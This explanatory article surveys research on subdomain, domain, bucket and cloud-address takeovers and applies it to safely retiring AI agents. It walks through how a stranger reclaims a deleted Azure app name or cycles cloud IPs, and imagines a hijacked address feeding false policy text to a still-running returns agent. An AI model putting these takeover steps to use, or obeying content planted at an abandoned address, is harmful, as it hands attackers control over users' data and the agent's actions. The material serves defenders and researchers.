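# What abandoned infrastructure takeovers reveal about decommissioning AI agents safely

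## What can be left behind when a service or an AI agent is shut down?

An operator decommissions an online service by stopping its programs, giving up the machines and storage they ran on, and closing the associated accounts. But a service also has names, such as a web address or the title of a software package in a public catalogue, and these remain in other people's links, programs and settings after the service ends. If a name becomes free, a stranger can take it over and receive what people and programs still send to its former holder. Researchers have found that these takeovers happen on a large scale.

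An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with some access of its own. Agents depend on the same kinds of names, accounts and keys as older services, so their owners can leave the same things behind. Unlike an abandoned website, an agent left running also keeps choosing actions. Researchers have measured takeovers of web addresses for about ten years but takeovers of agent components only since 2025, so anyone retiring an agent today has to rely heavily on the research on web addresses.

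### How a name leads to a server

Machines on the internet reach one another by numeric address, but people and programs mostly use names, which the Domain Name System (DNS) turns into addresses. DNS is a distributed database of records, each of which attaches data to a name.

When a browser looks up www.foo.com for the first time, a resolver, typically a server at the office or the internet provider, works through the name from right to left. It queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the name server that holds foo.com's records, and that server returns the address. The browser then connects to whatever machine has the address at that moment.

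An A record maps a name to a numeric address. A CNAME record makes one name an alias of another, so the resolver must then look up the second name. An MX record identifies the server that accepts a domain's mail. An NS record assigns a whole branch of names to a name server, which *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) calls delegation. Whoever holds foo.com can create any number of subdomains, such as shop.foo.com, and large organisations accumulate many of them.

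*All Your DNS Records Point to Us* (Liu, Hao and Wang, 2016) compares a DNS record to a pointer in a computer program. A pointer dangles when the program has released the memory it points to, and a DNS record dangles when its owner has released the machine or name it points to. A link, a line in a settings file or a catalogue entry can also dangle, and the wider term for all of these is *dangling reference*.

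Some dangling records are harmless. Liu and colleagues call one unsafe only if somebody else could get control of the abandoned resource. A record that points to an address in a university's own block is generally safe, because outsiders cannot easily obtain that address. A record that points into a cloud provider's shared pool can be unsafe, because another customer may be able to obtain the address. No step in the lookup checks whether the machine at the end still belongs to the holder of the name. The browser's padlock doesn't help either, because an attacker who controls a subdomain can obtain a valid security certificate for it, as Microsoft warns in its guidance on subdomain takeover.

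How much a stranger gains depends on the type of record. A dangling A or CNAME record lets the stranger control what visitors see at one name, and a dangling MX record may let the stranger receive the domain's mail. A dangling NS record is worse because the stranger's name server can direct visitors for any name in that branch to any address. Administrators tend to miss stale MX and NS records, partly because a domain usually has several of each as backups and the others still work.

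### How names become free again

A customer holds a domain name for a fixed term, usually one to ten years at a time, by registering it through a registrar, a company that acts as go-between with the operator of .com or another top-level domain. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, sets out what happens when the customer of a generic domain such as .com does not renew in its *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*. The registrar must send reminders about a month and about a week before expiry, and another within five days afterwards. It may delete the registration at any time after expiry, but must first interrupt the domain's normal working, in most cases for at least eight days. Deletion starts a 30-day redemption period in which only the former holder can restore the name. According to ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018), the name then spends five more days pending deletion,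 after which anyone can register it.

Those 35 days are a short *name hold*, a period after release in which nobody else may register the name. They protect a holder who forgot to pay, but do much less for people who still rely on a domain that its holder gave up on purpose, unless someone notices the outage and corrects the link. A reminder sent to an address at the expired domain may never arrive, so ICANN advises registrars to ask for a second email address outside the domain.

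Cloud services hand out names and addresses faster and with fewer formalities. A customer who starts a virtual machine gets a numeric address from a shared pool and returns it when the machine is shut down. Liu and colleagues found that addresses released on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds became available to other customers immediately. Allocation was more or less random, so a stranger needed some luck to get a particular address, but they could keep requesting and releasing addresses until they got it.

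Some services let customers choose a name that anyone can pick again after its release. Taking over such a *user-chosen name* doesn't depend on luck. In Microsoft's example, a company names a web app app-contogreat-dev-001, which gives it an address ending in azurewebsites.net. The company adds a CNAME record so that visitors can use greatapp.contoso.com, then later deletes the app but forgets the record. If another customer creates an app called app-contogreat-dev-001, visitors to greatapp.contoso.com will reach the new app, unless the company has set up an ownership check on its domain. For some addresses, Microsoft offers labels that include a string of characters specific to the customer, so a different customer who enters the same name gets a different address.

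A similar problem occurs on shared platforms. A merchant who uses the shop-hosting company Shopify can point shop.alice.com at Shopify's common address and then claim that name in the account settings. Liu and colleagues found that most such services did not verify that an account owned the name it claimed, so if the merchant left and the DNS record stayed, another account could claim shop.alice.com.

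Software packages, bundles of code that other programs load, also have names that publishers choose. npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, let a publisher take almost any name that is free, and other people's programs then request the package by that name. Each is a *registry*, a public catalogue from which people find or install packages, models, tools or agents. (DNS specialists use the same word for the operator of a domain such as .com.)

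### Credentials

A credential is what a program presents to show that it may use a service. The simplest kind is an API key, a long string that a service issues once and then accepts, usually from anyone who presents it. OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you choose whether to let an app read your calendar, uses tokens that normally have limited permissions and an expiry time. A program that runs longer than its token lasts needs a way to renew it.

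Wiping an agent's disk deletes its copy of a credential, such as a key, but does not disable the credential. The service that issued the key keeps its own record and will accept the key until it expires or somebody *revokes* it, which means withdrawing it so that it no longer works. Until then, any other copy, such as one in a backup or a colleague's settings file, remains usable.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that revoking an agent's credentials is not enough. An agent may have an identity, meaning its own account, and somebody can issue new credentials to that account if it survives. The paper therefore recommends deleting the identity and passing the deletion on to every connected system. This is advice from identity specialists, not a measured result, though the reasoning seems sound.

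### The parts of an agent deployment

People who build agents define them more narrowly than a shutdown requires. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists tools, instructions and memory as the components. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which documents a service that runs agents for customers, lists "the model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers, and skills". Neither list includes the timer that starts the agent at night or the catalogue entry through which strangers find it, which a shutdown also has to cover.

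| Part | What it is | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | The address to which the agent's program sends text for the language model | With the model provider |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets the agent's role and limits, including any agent skills | On the agent platform or in a code repository |
| Tools | Functions that let the agent read data or act | On the owner's servers or another company's |
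| Credentials | Keys and tokens for the model, the tools and other services | In a secret store, with a matching record at each issuing service |
| Memory | What the agent keeps from one session to the next | In a database or memory store |
| Scheduled jobs | Timers that start the agent | In a separate scheduler |
| Sub-agents | Other agents to which it hands tasks | On the same platform or elsewhere |
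| Web address | The name by which others reach the agent | In DNS |
| Registry listing | An entry through which others find or install it | In a public catalogue |

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. Agents often access tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. Some servers run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, and others run at a web address. Outsiders supply many of these servers. *AgentFlow* (2026), a method for mapping an agent's dependencies, describes a supply chain in which third parties publish tools, MCP servers and skills for agents to discover and install.

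The agent's side of that connection is usually a settings file, which remains after the agent is shut down. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a detector for unapproved agents on company computers, treats these files as evidence that an agent is installed, even if it is not running. The detector reads only the files in a user's profile, so it misses MCP servers that a project declares in its own folder. A forgotten settings file also matters more than it did two years ago, because agents now make more use of tools that change something in the world rather than only read it. The paper cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which such tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

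On Anthropic's platform, each run of an agent is a session. Anthropic's *Session operations* states that deleting a session removes its record, its events and the sandbox it worked in, but that memory stores, credential vaults, skills, environments and the agent definition are separate resources and remain. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the keys in a vault never enter the sandbox, which holds only a placeholder, and that the platform attaches the real key to outgoing requests. This is a sensible defence against leaks, but it also means that deleting the sandbox does not delete the key.

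A schedule is also separate from the sessions it starts. Each time the timer fires, it starts a new session, so ending last night's session does not prevent tonight's. Pausing the schedule stops new scheduled runs, but running sessions continue and people can still start runs by hand. Archiving the agent also archives its schedule, according to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, so an operator who knows to archive the agent can end both in one step. A company that built its own agent from a server, a timer and a few scripts may have no single step that does this.

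*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds several easily overlooked items, including queued messages, webhooks (addresses that another service contacts when something happens), reservations and automatic retries. Each can carry out or trigger work after the program that created it has ended. In Zhu and Wang's analysis, the end of a process shows only that one process has ended.

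Sub-agents make it harder to see who is responsible. South notes that services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, so an unattended agent's activity can look like an employee's work. MCP also allowed any program to register with a server and obtain credentials without a link to a developer or organisation, so anyone who later finds the program in the server's records has nobody to ask about it.

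An organisation could answer many of these questions by keeping an *inventory*, an up-to-date list of what it runs, who owns each item and what depends on it. Companies already keep lists of their software components, but these record what code an agent contains, not what it is allowed to do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a record that also covers the agent's owner, purpose, tools, memory, credential scope and delegation to other agents. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents, which shows that the format is workable but not that it prevents problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the owner, purpose and permitted tools before the agent gets its first credential. It also separates "retired" from "suspended", so that a retired agent loses its access but the record of what it did is kept.

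### Missing targets and missing owners

Two things can go wrong when a service or an agent reaches the end of its use. The first is that the target is gone but references to it remain. A stranger can then acquire the target's name and wait for *callers*, meaning any person, program or agent that still contacts that name. This can happen even if the former owner has nothing running. Either removing the references or keeping the name fixes the problem.

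In the other case, an *orphaned deployment*, the service or agent still runs with its access but has no owner. This can happen even if the former owner is still at the company, as long as nobody regards the agent as theirs any more. The agent can cause harm without a stranger acquiring anything, because it still has its permissions and uses them. What it can do may also change without anyone touching its code, if the operator of a tool server adds a function or rewrites a description. Somebody has to find the agent and withdraw its access, because deleting a DNS record does not help.

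The studies of domains and packages mostly concern missing targets. One likely reason is that anyone can scan public DNS records, while researchers cannot count orphaned agents behind a company's login. The studies' findings should therefore apply fairly directly to an agent's web address, packages and registry listing. They are much less useful for understanding what an agent does with access that nobody has withdrawn.

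### A shop's returns agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles product returns. Customers reach it at returns.shop.example, a CNAME for a cloud app the shop named shop-returns. The agent looks up orders and issues refunds through its own MCP server, which uses an API key from the shop's payment company. Every night, a job on a separate scheduler starts a session to clear open requests in the order database, and a sub-agent with its own mailbox token emails the customers. The shop then moves its returns to an outside firm, and an engineer stops the agent's main process.

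Suppose a shop turns off the website chat window for its AI agent. The agent looks shut down, but the MCP server still offers a refund tool and the payment company still accepts the key. The scheduler starts a new session overnight, and refunds go out with nobody reading the log. The sub-agent also still has its token and can send mail in the shop's name.

Some months later, a colleague trimming the cloud bill deletes shop-returns but leaves its DNS record, which should have been removed first. The app's name is now free, and unless the cloud provider checks who owns returns.shop.example, anyone who creates a new app called shop-returns will receive the customers who follow the link in an old order email. The nightly job may also call that address. If its instructions tell it to read the returns policy there, the new app's owner can write the policy that the shop's own agent applies to refunds.

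## How do strangers take over abandoned cloud addresses, and how often?

The shop in the example deleted an app and left behind the DNS record that pointed to it. A stranger must find that record before exploiting it. Companies rarely publish lists of their subdomains, but public data makes the search easy. Passive DNS services collect the names that resolvers around the world have looked up. Issuers of website security certificates also record the names they certify in public lists called Certificate Transparency logs. An attacker can gather millions of names from these sources and check where each points.

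### Taking over a deleted cloud site

Suppose the shop's app ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, describe how a stranger takes over a deleted site there. In the shop's case the steps would be these:

1. The attacker looks up returns.shop.example and receives a CNAME record for shop-returns.azurewebsites.net. The ending shows that the target is an Azure web app, and the first part is the name the shop chose for it.
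2. The attacker checks whether an app called shop-returns still exists.
3. If it doesn't, the attacker creates one from their own account, and Azure directs shop-returns.azurewebsites.net to the new app.
4. The attacker enters returns.shop.example in the new app's settings, so that Azure's shared servers know which app should answer requests for that name. An ownership check, if the shop has set one up, stops the attacker here.

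The attacker needs no password and never touches the shop's systems.

The kind of resource the owner gave up determines what the attacker can do next. Taking over a storage folder gives the attacker control only of the pages visitors see, while taking over a web app or a virtual machine also gives them the visitors' full requests. Those requests may contain cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. A browser may send a cookie set for shop.example to all its subdomains, including the abandoned one, so the takeover of a forgotten returns page can endanger customers' accounts on the main site. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues, 2020) traces this sharing of cookies to an assumption in the web's original design that one owner controls all of a domain's subdomains.

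Some owners also create a wildcard record, which sends every subdomain they haven't listed separately to one hosting service. Squarcina and colleagues found services that let any customer claim a name under such a record, even when another customer had already claimed the parent name. An attacker could then claim a subdomain the owner had never used.

### Drawing an address from a shared pool

A released numeric address is harder to get, because the attacker has to keep requesting addresses from the provider's pool until that one comes up. Borgolte, Fiebig and colleagues measured how long that takes in *Cloud Strife* (2018). For about five weeks in 2017, they requested five addresses at a time in every region of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, released them immediately and waited ten seconds before the next batch. They made about 14 million allocations, which cost $31.06 in total, and saw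 1.6 million different addresses.

Borgolte and colleagues received the same address again within a day on average in most of Amazon's regions, and results on Azure were similar. They had worked slowly to avoid disrupting the clouds. They calculated from Amazon's request limit that an attacker working at full speed could obtain a freshly released address in 2 to 61 seconds, and estimated that cycling through the necessary addresses would cost less than a dollar. They tried a full takeover only on a domain they owned.

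This speed creates a risk even for owners who update their records on time. Resolvers keep copies of DNS records for minutes or hours, so some visitors still go to the old address after the record changes. A careful owner changes the record, waits for the copies to expire and only then releases the address. Some risk remains even then, because some resolvers keep copies for longer than they should.

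In November 2026 the security firm Intruder showed that the method still works on other people's domains. Its *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* describes how researchers cycled through Amazon addresses until they held the ones that five treasury.gov subdomains still pointed to. The whole test produced 28 takeovers in 48 hours, according to Faisal (2026) in *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each*. Intruder reported the five Treasury subdomains, which no longer have the flaw, and said that nobody had accessed government data. The firm sells security scanning and benefits from alarm about forgotten records, but a takeover of a live government subdomain is hard to dismiss as marketing.

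### Counting exposed names

Studies of this problem measure three things. *Exposure* means a stranger could probably take over a name. A *demonstrated takeover* means a researcher has done it, and *observed abuse* means somebody has taken over a name and used it for their own ends. The early studies mostly measured exposure.

Liu and colleagues made the first large count in 2016. They examined the million most popular domains, using lists from seven years, along with subdomains of the top 10,000 sites and of American university and government domains. They found 467 exploitable records in 277 of the top 10,000 domains and 52 university domains. In total, they confirmed 791 dangling records and found another 5,982 potential ones. The second number is less certain because they could not obtain every address in the cloud pools, so they counted addresses that did not respond.

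Two years later, Borgolte and colleagues tested 130 million domains and subdomains that pointed to addresses in three clouds, checking each about every six hours for 60 days. At some point during that time, 702,180 of them, or about 0.5%, pointed to an address that seemed to be available, far more than the earlier number.

In about 80% of these cases, the owner was moving a service that was still in use and released the old address before updating the record, leaving a gap that may close within hours. In another 2% or so, the domain had several records and only some were out of date. Abandoned names, which are the ones that matter for decommissioning, made up about 17%, or roughly 120,000. Later evidence suggests that these names are more attractive targets than Borgolte and colleagues thought. They had considered them the least attractive because hardly anyone visits a discontinued service.

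In a study published in 2021, Squarcina and colleagues searched a smaller group of sites more thoroughly. They listed 26 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular sites and found exploitable flaws at 887 of those sites, including cnn.com, harvard.edu and cisco.com. They also examined 31 hosting and other services to see which would let a stranger claim a customer's domain name.

The three studies counted 467 records, 702,180 domains and subdomains, and 887 whole sites. Because the units, samples and tests all differed, these figures can't be read as a trend. The studies do show that exposure was common enough to affect some of the best-run organisations on the internet.

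### Why probes miscount

To find out whether anything still runs at an address, a researcher sends it a message and waits for a reply. The simplest message is a ping, but many firewalls discard pings, so a working server can look abandoned. Researchers can instead try to connect to one of the machine's ports, the numbered entrances that different services use. But cloud providers often run many customers' sites on one server, which will accept a connection even if the site being checked is gone, so that site can seem to be still running.

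Frieß and colleagues compared the methods on names that attackers had taken over. Of these names, 72% responded to pings, 93% to port connections, and 89% to requests for the web page by name. Judged against the page requests, pings overcounted dead names and port connections undercounted them.

These percentages can't be used directly to correct the earlier counts. Borgolte and colleagues treated an address as occupied if it answered either a ping or a message to any of 36 common ports, so their error should be smaller than with pings alone. They called their total an upper bound, because a strict firewall on an occupied address could still block every probe. But the total also leaves out names that nobody looked up during the study. And if the provider had already given a released address to another customer, that customer's machine would answer and the record would be counted as safe,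 even though it now pointed to a stranger's machine.

Even a perfect probe would not show whether a stranger could take over a vacant name, because the provider may refuse to give it to anyone else. The only way to find out is to check the provider's rules or try to register the name.

### What attackers did with the names

Frieß and colleagues were the first to measure abuse on a large scale. In January 2020 they began monitoring 1.5 million names that pointed to cloud services and belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. After a few months they noticed that some long-inactive names were online again, showing almost identical maintenance notices in various languages. Each of these sites also contained thousands of other pages. The researchers kept adding names for three years, until they were monitoring 3.1 million.

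Hijacks were hard to tell from ordinary redesigns, since both change a site's content. The researchers regularly sampled each site's front page and its sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages for search engines. They looked for groups of unrelated sites that had changed in the same way at about the same time, and inspected the new content by hand. From it they derived signatures of a hijack, such as the misspelling "Comming soon", a particular script, or a sitemap that suddenly listed thousands of pages. They tested every signature on sites they knew to be harmless and discarded any signature that matched one.

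The one remaining innocent explanation, a bulk update by a single registrar, is unlikely. Registrars fill unused domains with advertising and may change thousands of these pages at once, but the names in 89% of groups came from at least two registrars, and in a third of groups from four or more. The researchers also notified more than 300 of the affected organisations, which confirmed the abuse.

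They found 20,904 hijacks involving 17,698 different names. That is about 0.6% of the names they were following by the end, but it includes names belonging to 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. One organisation lost more than 100 subdomains. Many hijacks ended within 15 days, but over a third lasted more than 65 days and some more than a year. The number of names under attackers' control at any one time rose from late 2021 into 2023, though some of that rise may reflect the growing number of names being followed.

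About 75% of the pages the researchers collected contained search-engine spam. Search engines tend to rank a page higher if it belongs to an old and respected domain, so the hijackers filled each subdomain with an average of about 32,000 pages to benefit from the parent domain's reputation. Many of the pages advertised gambling, much of it aimed at Indonesia, where gambling is illegal. The researchers also found a gambling site that paid for each visitor and new account the hijackers sent. Shared phone numbers, links and social media accounts connected 743 of the hijacked names to a single operation.

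This business can make an abandoned name valuable even though nobody visits it any more, because the search engine brings the hijacker new visitors.

Frieß and colleagues found almost no malware on the hijacked sites, although earlier researchers had expected it to be a main use of them. They downloaded 2,628 program files from links on the sites. Most of the Android apps among them were for gambling, and virus scanners identified only two Windows files as Trojans, programs that hide a harmful function. There was some sign of theft, as a firm that monitors criminal marketplaces helped the researchers find 83 stolen login cookies linked to three of the hijacked subdomains and dating from when strangers controlled them. Security companies' blocklists offered little protection, since only 135 of the hijacked names appeared on any of them.

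However, the method only finds abuse that looks alike on many sites. It would probably miss a phishing page written for one company's staff, because that page would share no pattern with others. The true number of hijacks is therefore probably higher, and the 75% describes mass-produced abuse better than targeted attacks. The researchers based the spam figure on 100 pages they inspected by hand, and extended it to the rest by matching keywords. One of the paper's five authors works for IONIX, a security company, but the paper describes its method in enough detail for others to criticise it.

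Later reports suggest that hijackers use abandoned addresses for more than spam. Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* describes a group that took over subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention through dangling CNAME records. The group used hijacked subdomains like these to send visitors to fake virus warnings, phishing pages and malware downloads, among other things. Infoblox sells DNS security, and a profile of one group cannot show how common malware has become. It does show that some hijackers spread malware, which was nearly absent from hijacks between 2020 and 2023.

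### Data that still arrives for former tenants

A stranger who takes over an address can also record the traffic sent to it, which is much less conspicuous than publishing spam. Pauley, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) tested what such a stranger would receive in *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds*. Over 101 days from March 2021, they started more than 3 million servers in one Amazon region and recorded the incoming traffic. Amazon assigned the servers 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the region's available pool.

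The researchers identified 5,446 domains that they could have exploited because a DNS record still pointed to an address the cloud provider had assigned to them. Of these, 23 were among the 1,000 most popular domains. They also received more than 5 million messages from other cloud services, many with sensitive content such as financial transactions, locations and personal information. Nobody had to be tricked into sending these messages, because the senders were programs still doing what somebody had set them up to do.

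Pauley told IT Brew (2022) about a financial company that had run a cloud server to receive transaction messages. When the company shut the server down, the address went back to Amazon, but the messages kept coming, and whoever held the address next would have received them. Pauley and McDaniel's *Cloud Squatting*, a Q&A about the study, describes other cases in which mobile phones kept sending tracking data to companies that no longer collected it.

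Some of these callers never consult DNS because the numeric address is saved in another server's settings or written into a mobile app. Pauley's *Securing Cloud Services against Squatting Attacks* points out that such an app will keep contacting the address until an update removes it. A company that scans its DNS records for dangling entries will not find these references, and its logs will not show the leak because the data never reaches the company. This may be the most relevant result in the older research for someone retiring an AI agent, since an agent's tools, timers and webhooks are callers of this kind and often send more than a request for a page. If the shop's nightly job had stored the numeric address of a server the shop later gave up, it could send order details to the next cloud customer who received that address.

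Frieß and colleagues, by contrast, found that all 20,904 hijacks in their data involved user-chosen names and none involved a numeric address. They concluded that attackers prefer a resource they can be sure of getting by typing its name over one that is assigned at random.

That explanation is convincing for spam. The researchers' list included names with records for numeric addresses, so a large spam campaign that used such addresses would probably have shown up. A spammer who needs thousands of names also has little reason to cycle through a pool of addresses for each one. But the search could not have detected somebody who took an address and only recorded what arrived, because there would have been no page to inspect. A program with a saved numeric address would not have appeared on the list of names.

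The two studies are compatible. Pauley and colleagues showed that a stranger can receive other people's data by holding a released address, and Frieß and colleagues showed that mass hijackers used a different route. *Cloud Squatting* calls it an open question whether criminals collect data by holding released addresses. Intruder's price of about $3 per name suggests that cost would not deter anyone who wanted one particular target.

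### A simulation with unclear totals

In *Danglegeddon* (2026), the security firm Silent Push tried to estimate how far one attacker could get. It covered about 12,500 domains belonging to organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws, including government bodies and Fortune 500 companies, and concentrated on services hosted by Microsoft. The firm found 85,254 dangling records and kept about 16,500 for closer review. The language model Claude Opus 5 helped write scripts that compared the records with a public list of services known to allow takeovers, and within hours the team had a program that could claim the vulnerable names in bulk.

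The summary figures are harder to interpret. Silent Push reports 16,000 dangling subdomains, of which it "automated the takeover" of 4,000. Another 7,000 needed further checks, and "5,000 of those" were safe because of the provider's safeguards. The three smaller figures add up to exactly 16,000, so they are more likely to be separate groups. In that case, a quarter of the subdomains were open to takeover, a little under a third were protected and the remaining 44% were undecided. If the 5,000 are instead part of the 7,000, the report gives no result for another 5,000 subdomains.

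It is also unclear whether the team carried out all 4,000 takeovers. The report describes the automated system as "one button away" from a mass attack, which suggests that the team did not carry one out. It documents individual takeovers at four organisations: a US federal agency, a French bank, an American carmaker and a pharmaceutical company. The cautious reading is that Silent Push found about 4,000 exposed subdomains and demonstrated four takeovers. Silent Push did not observe any abuse.

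The sample cannot support an estimate for the whole internet. Organisations that invite reports of flaws may be more careful than most, and a few of them can account for much of the total. The carmaker had 1,437 dangling CNAME records under one domain, while the bank had 27. Silent Push also sells the monitoring platform it used to find the records, and recommends it as part of the remedy.

The report's damage estimates deserve the least weight. It suggests that the pharmaceutical industry could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, assuming a takeover would spread from one company to others that use Microsoft's cloud. But it also states that a hijacked subdomain is not in itself an intrusion, and that an attacker would need to find further mistakes before reaching internal systems. The four demonstrations stopped at the subdomain, so they don't show that an attacker could have gone further.

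## Who keeps contacting an expired domain or a deleted storage bucket?

The hijacked subdomains described so far belonged to organisations that still held the main domain. A company that closes or changes its name may give up the whole domain, and a stranger can then buy it and control every address under it. A deleted storage bucket can cause trouble even if its owner has removed every DNS record, because other people's programs may still contain the bucket's address. The harm a stranger can do depends on which people and programs still contact the abandoned address, and researchers have studied this by acquiring abandoned names and recording what arrived.

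### From a missed renewal to a new owner

*Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) reports that registrars usually delete an unrenewed .com domain within 45 days of expiry. The 35-day hold starts after deletion, so the whole process takes about five to twelve weeks. One of the paper's examples, doctorcompany.net, expired on 7 February 2014 and became available again 81 days later. Within another month, malware was trying to contact it.

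Drop-catchers, companies that specialise in expired domain names, register the most valuable ones within seconds of their release. They look for short names and for sites with a good popularity ranking. A name that only programs used, such as the address of an update server, is often neither short nor highly ranked, so anyone can buy it later at the ordinary price.

Users of gimp.org, the home of a free image editor, noticed an outage before the domain was released and reported it in time for the owner to recover the name. But Benedictine University in the United States had no outage to notice. It relied partly on name servers under bobbroadband.com, and when that domain expired in 2012, the university's other name servers kept answering. A search-engine marketing company bought the domain, and its servers then sent some of the university's web and email traffic to an advertising site.

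### Why trust stays with the name

The buyer of an expired domain gains what Lever and colleagues call *residual trust*, the reputation the domain earned under earlier owners. DNS gives no notice when a domain changes owner, so old links and bookmarks lead to the new owner, who can read whatever callers send.

Anyone who registers an expired domain can receive mail sent to any address at it, including password reset messages. *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (2014) reports 214 expired domains in the European database of IP address holders. A stranger who registered them could have taken control of 773 blocks of 256 IP addresses each, and about 90% of the affected resources were still in use. Expired email domains also expose the accounts of people who publish software packages, which the next section covers.

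Requests also come from software whose settings still list an expired domain. Lever and colleagues inspected about 40,000 browser extensions and found 159 expired domains among the sites the extensions contacted and their developers' contact details. Some users of Debian, a version of Linux, had set their computers to fetch software from debian-multimedia.org. After the domain expired and an unknown party registered it, Debian's maintainers had to ask users to remove it from their settings by hand.

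Security filters often use allowlists of trusted sites, and a domain can stay on one after it changes hands. A domain can also keep a bad reputation. The makers of a 2013 film bought a domain for publicity, apparently without knowing that an earlier holder had used it for spam, and Facebook's filters blocked it.

The less often a system checks who owns a domain, the longer its outdated trust can last. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems that accept control of a domain as proof of identity. One, the Ethereum Name Service, connects domain names to cryptocurrency wallets in two ways. The older method checks the domain only during setup, and 24% of those connections had outlived the ownership they relied on. The newer method checks at every use and leaves no stale connections.

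Website certificates expire automatically, which limits the problem. About 3% of certificates for newly created domains had outlived the ownership behind them. Even so, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found more than 192,000 such certificates still in use on servers months after the domains had gone. The systems have different users, so comparing their percentages doesn't isolate the effect of design. However, the newer Ethereum method has no stale connections because of how it works.

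### Programs keep calling after people stop

In *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (2022), Miramirkhani and colleagues acted as an attacker with a small budget might. They searched for expired domains that resolvers had looked up at least a million times and that nobody had bought immediately. In one month in 2019 they found 550, discarded 321 that closely resembled others on the list, lost 57 to other buyers and registered the remaining 172. With 29 more from a pilot phase, they had 201 domains, which cost $1,464.64 in total. They ran a server behind each domain and answered every web request with an error page.

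Over four months the servers received about 651 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. Much of this traffic came from automated scanners, which probe every machine they can find, regardless of its domain. To filter these out, So and colleagues set up 52 control machines without domain names and classed any address that contacted one of them as a scanner. They also put hidden links on their error pages to catch web crawlers. They counted a request as genuine if it was for a page that had existed under the former owner, since a scanner was unlikely to guess it.

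About 229 million of the requests were attempts to log in to the machines, and the researchers could not attribute any of them to a former user. But at least half of the addresses that sent web requests seemed to belong to callers who did not know that the domain had changed hands. These callers were concentrated on a few domains. Only 7% of the domains drew more than 1% of their web callers from this group, and one former torrent tracker, which had helped file-sharing programs find each other, accounted for roughly 2 million of the group's 2.6 million addresses.

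Programs had also used several of the other busy domains. One had once served a tool that tracks the use of university computer rooms, and it received 144 million requests from about 52,000 addresses. Android apps no longer in Google's store contacted another. Two had belonged to a security company, which had used them to intercept traffic from infected computers. A criminal who bought them might have been able to take over those computers.

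Human visitors to a former sports news site stopped coming within a month, while programs kept contacting the computer-room tool and the Android service at a steady rate. From this, So and colleagues infer that nobody had updated the programs. A person who reaches an unfamiliar page will probably give up, but a program may repeat its request until its owner changes a setting.

By the time the researchers finished their analysis, they had let all 201 registrations expire and the domains were back on the market.

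### The old directory server for .mobi

WHOIS is a public directory of who has registered which domain, and each ending, such as .com or .mobi, has its own WHOIS server. The .mobi server moved to a new address some years before 2024, and its old domain, dotmobiregistry.net, expired around December 2023. Many programs have WHOIS server addresses written into their code, so they kept contacting the old one.

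watchTowr's *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* describes what happened when the security firm bought the domain. It started its own WHOIS server there on 30 August 2024, and by 4 September it had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems. Many came from mail servers, including some that belonged to governments and armed forces and were presumably checking the senders of incoming mail. Security services called as well. VirusTotal, which people use to check suspicious files and sites, displayed watchTowr's invented answers as if they were real.

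The most serious queries came from companies that issue website certificates. Some of them checked that a customer owned a domain by emailing the contact address in the domain's WHOIS record. watchTowr asked one issuer, GlobalSign, for a certificate for microsoft.mobi, and GlobalSign offered to send the confirmation to watchTowr's address. watchTowr stopped there and did not obtain a certificate. It wrote that numerous issuers were using its server, but it demonstrated the flaw only at GlobalSign. Another issuer it tried, Entrust, was using the correct server.

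The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, now runs the old address and passes on the correct answers. This protects the systems that still contact it and keeps them working. Google later asked the body that sets certificate rules to stop issuers from using WHOIS in this way.

### Deleted storage buckets

Amazon's S3 service stores files in *buckets*, and users chose the bucket names in the arrangement watchTowr tested. Anyone who followed a link to a missing bucket got an error message confirming that it no longer existed.

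In November 2024 watchTowr began searching software, documentation and installation instructions for references to deleted buckets. It focused on governments, large companies, technology firms and major open-source projects, because a problem there would affect many people. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* reports that the team registered about 150 of the bucket names and recorded more than 8 million requests in two months. The Register's Jessica Lyons gives the cost as $420.85. watchTowr says the bill also covered logging and searching the logs, so the names themselves cost very little.

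The requests came from the networks of NASA and other government bodies in several countries, armed forces, banks, universities and a major payment card company. watchTowr identified the networks by looking up the requests' IP addresses, which usually show whose network a request came from but not which person or machine sent it.

The requests were for software updates, programs to install, virtual machine images and templates for setting up cloud systems. More than a million were for files that list the components needed to build a program. Almost 3,000 IP addresses were still requesting updates to Houseparty, a social app that had shut down in 2021. Requests also arrived for a compiler that one project had once distributed from its bucket. The project had removed the link from its documentation in March 2015, but copies of the link remained elsewhere.

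Such references can be hard to trace. In one case, new devices that control remote access to company networks were requesting their settings from a deleted bucket, and whoever supplied those settings would have controlled the devices. watchTowr searched several versions of the devices' software but did not find the reference that caused these requests, and the manufacturer did not explain it. The manufacturer's employees were also trying to fetch templates from one of its deleted buckets.

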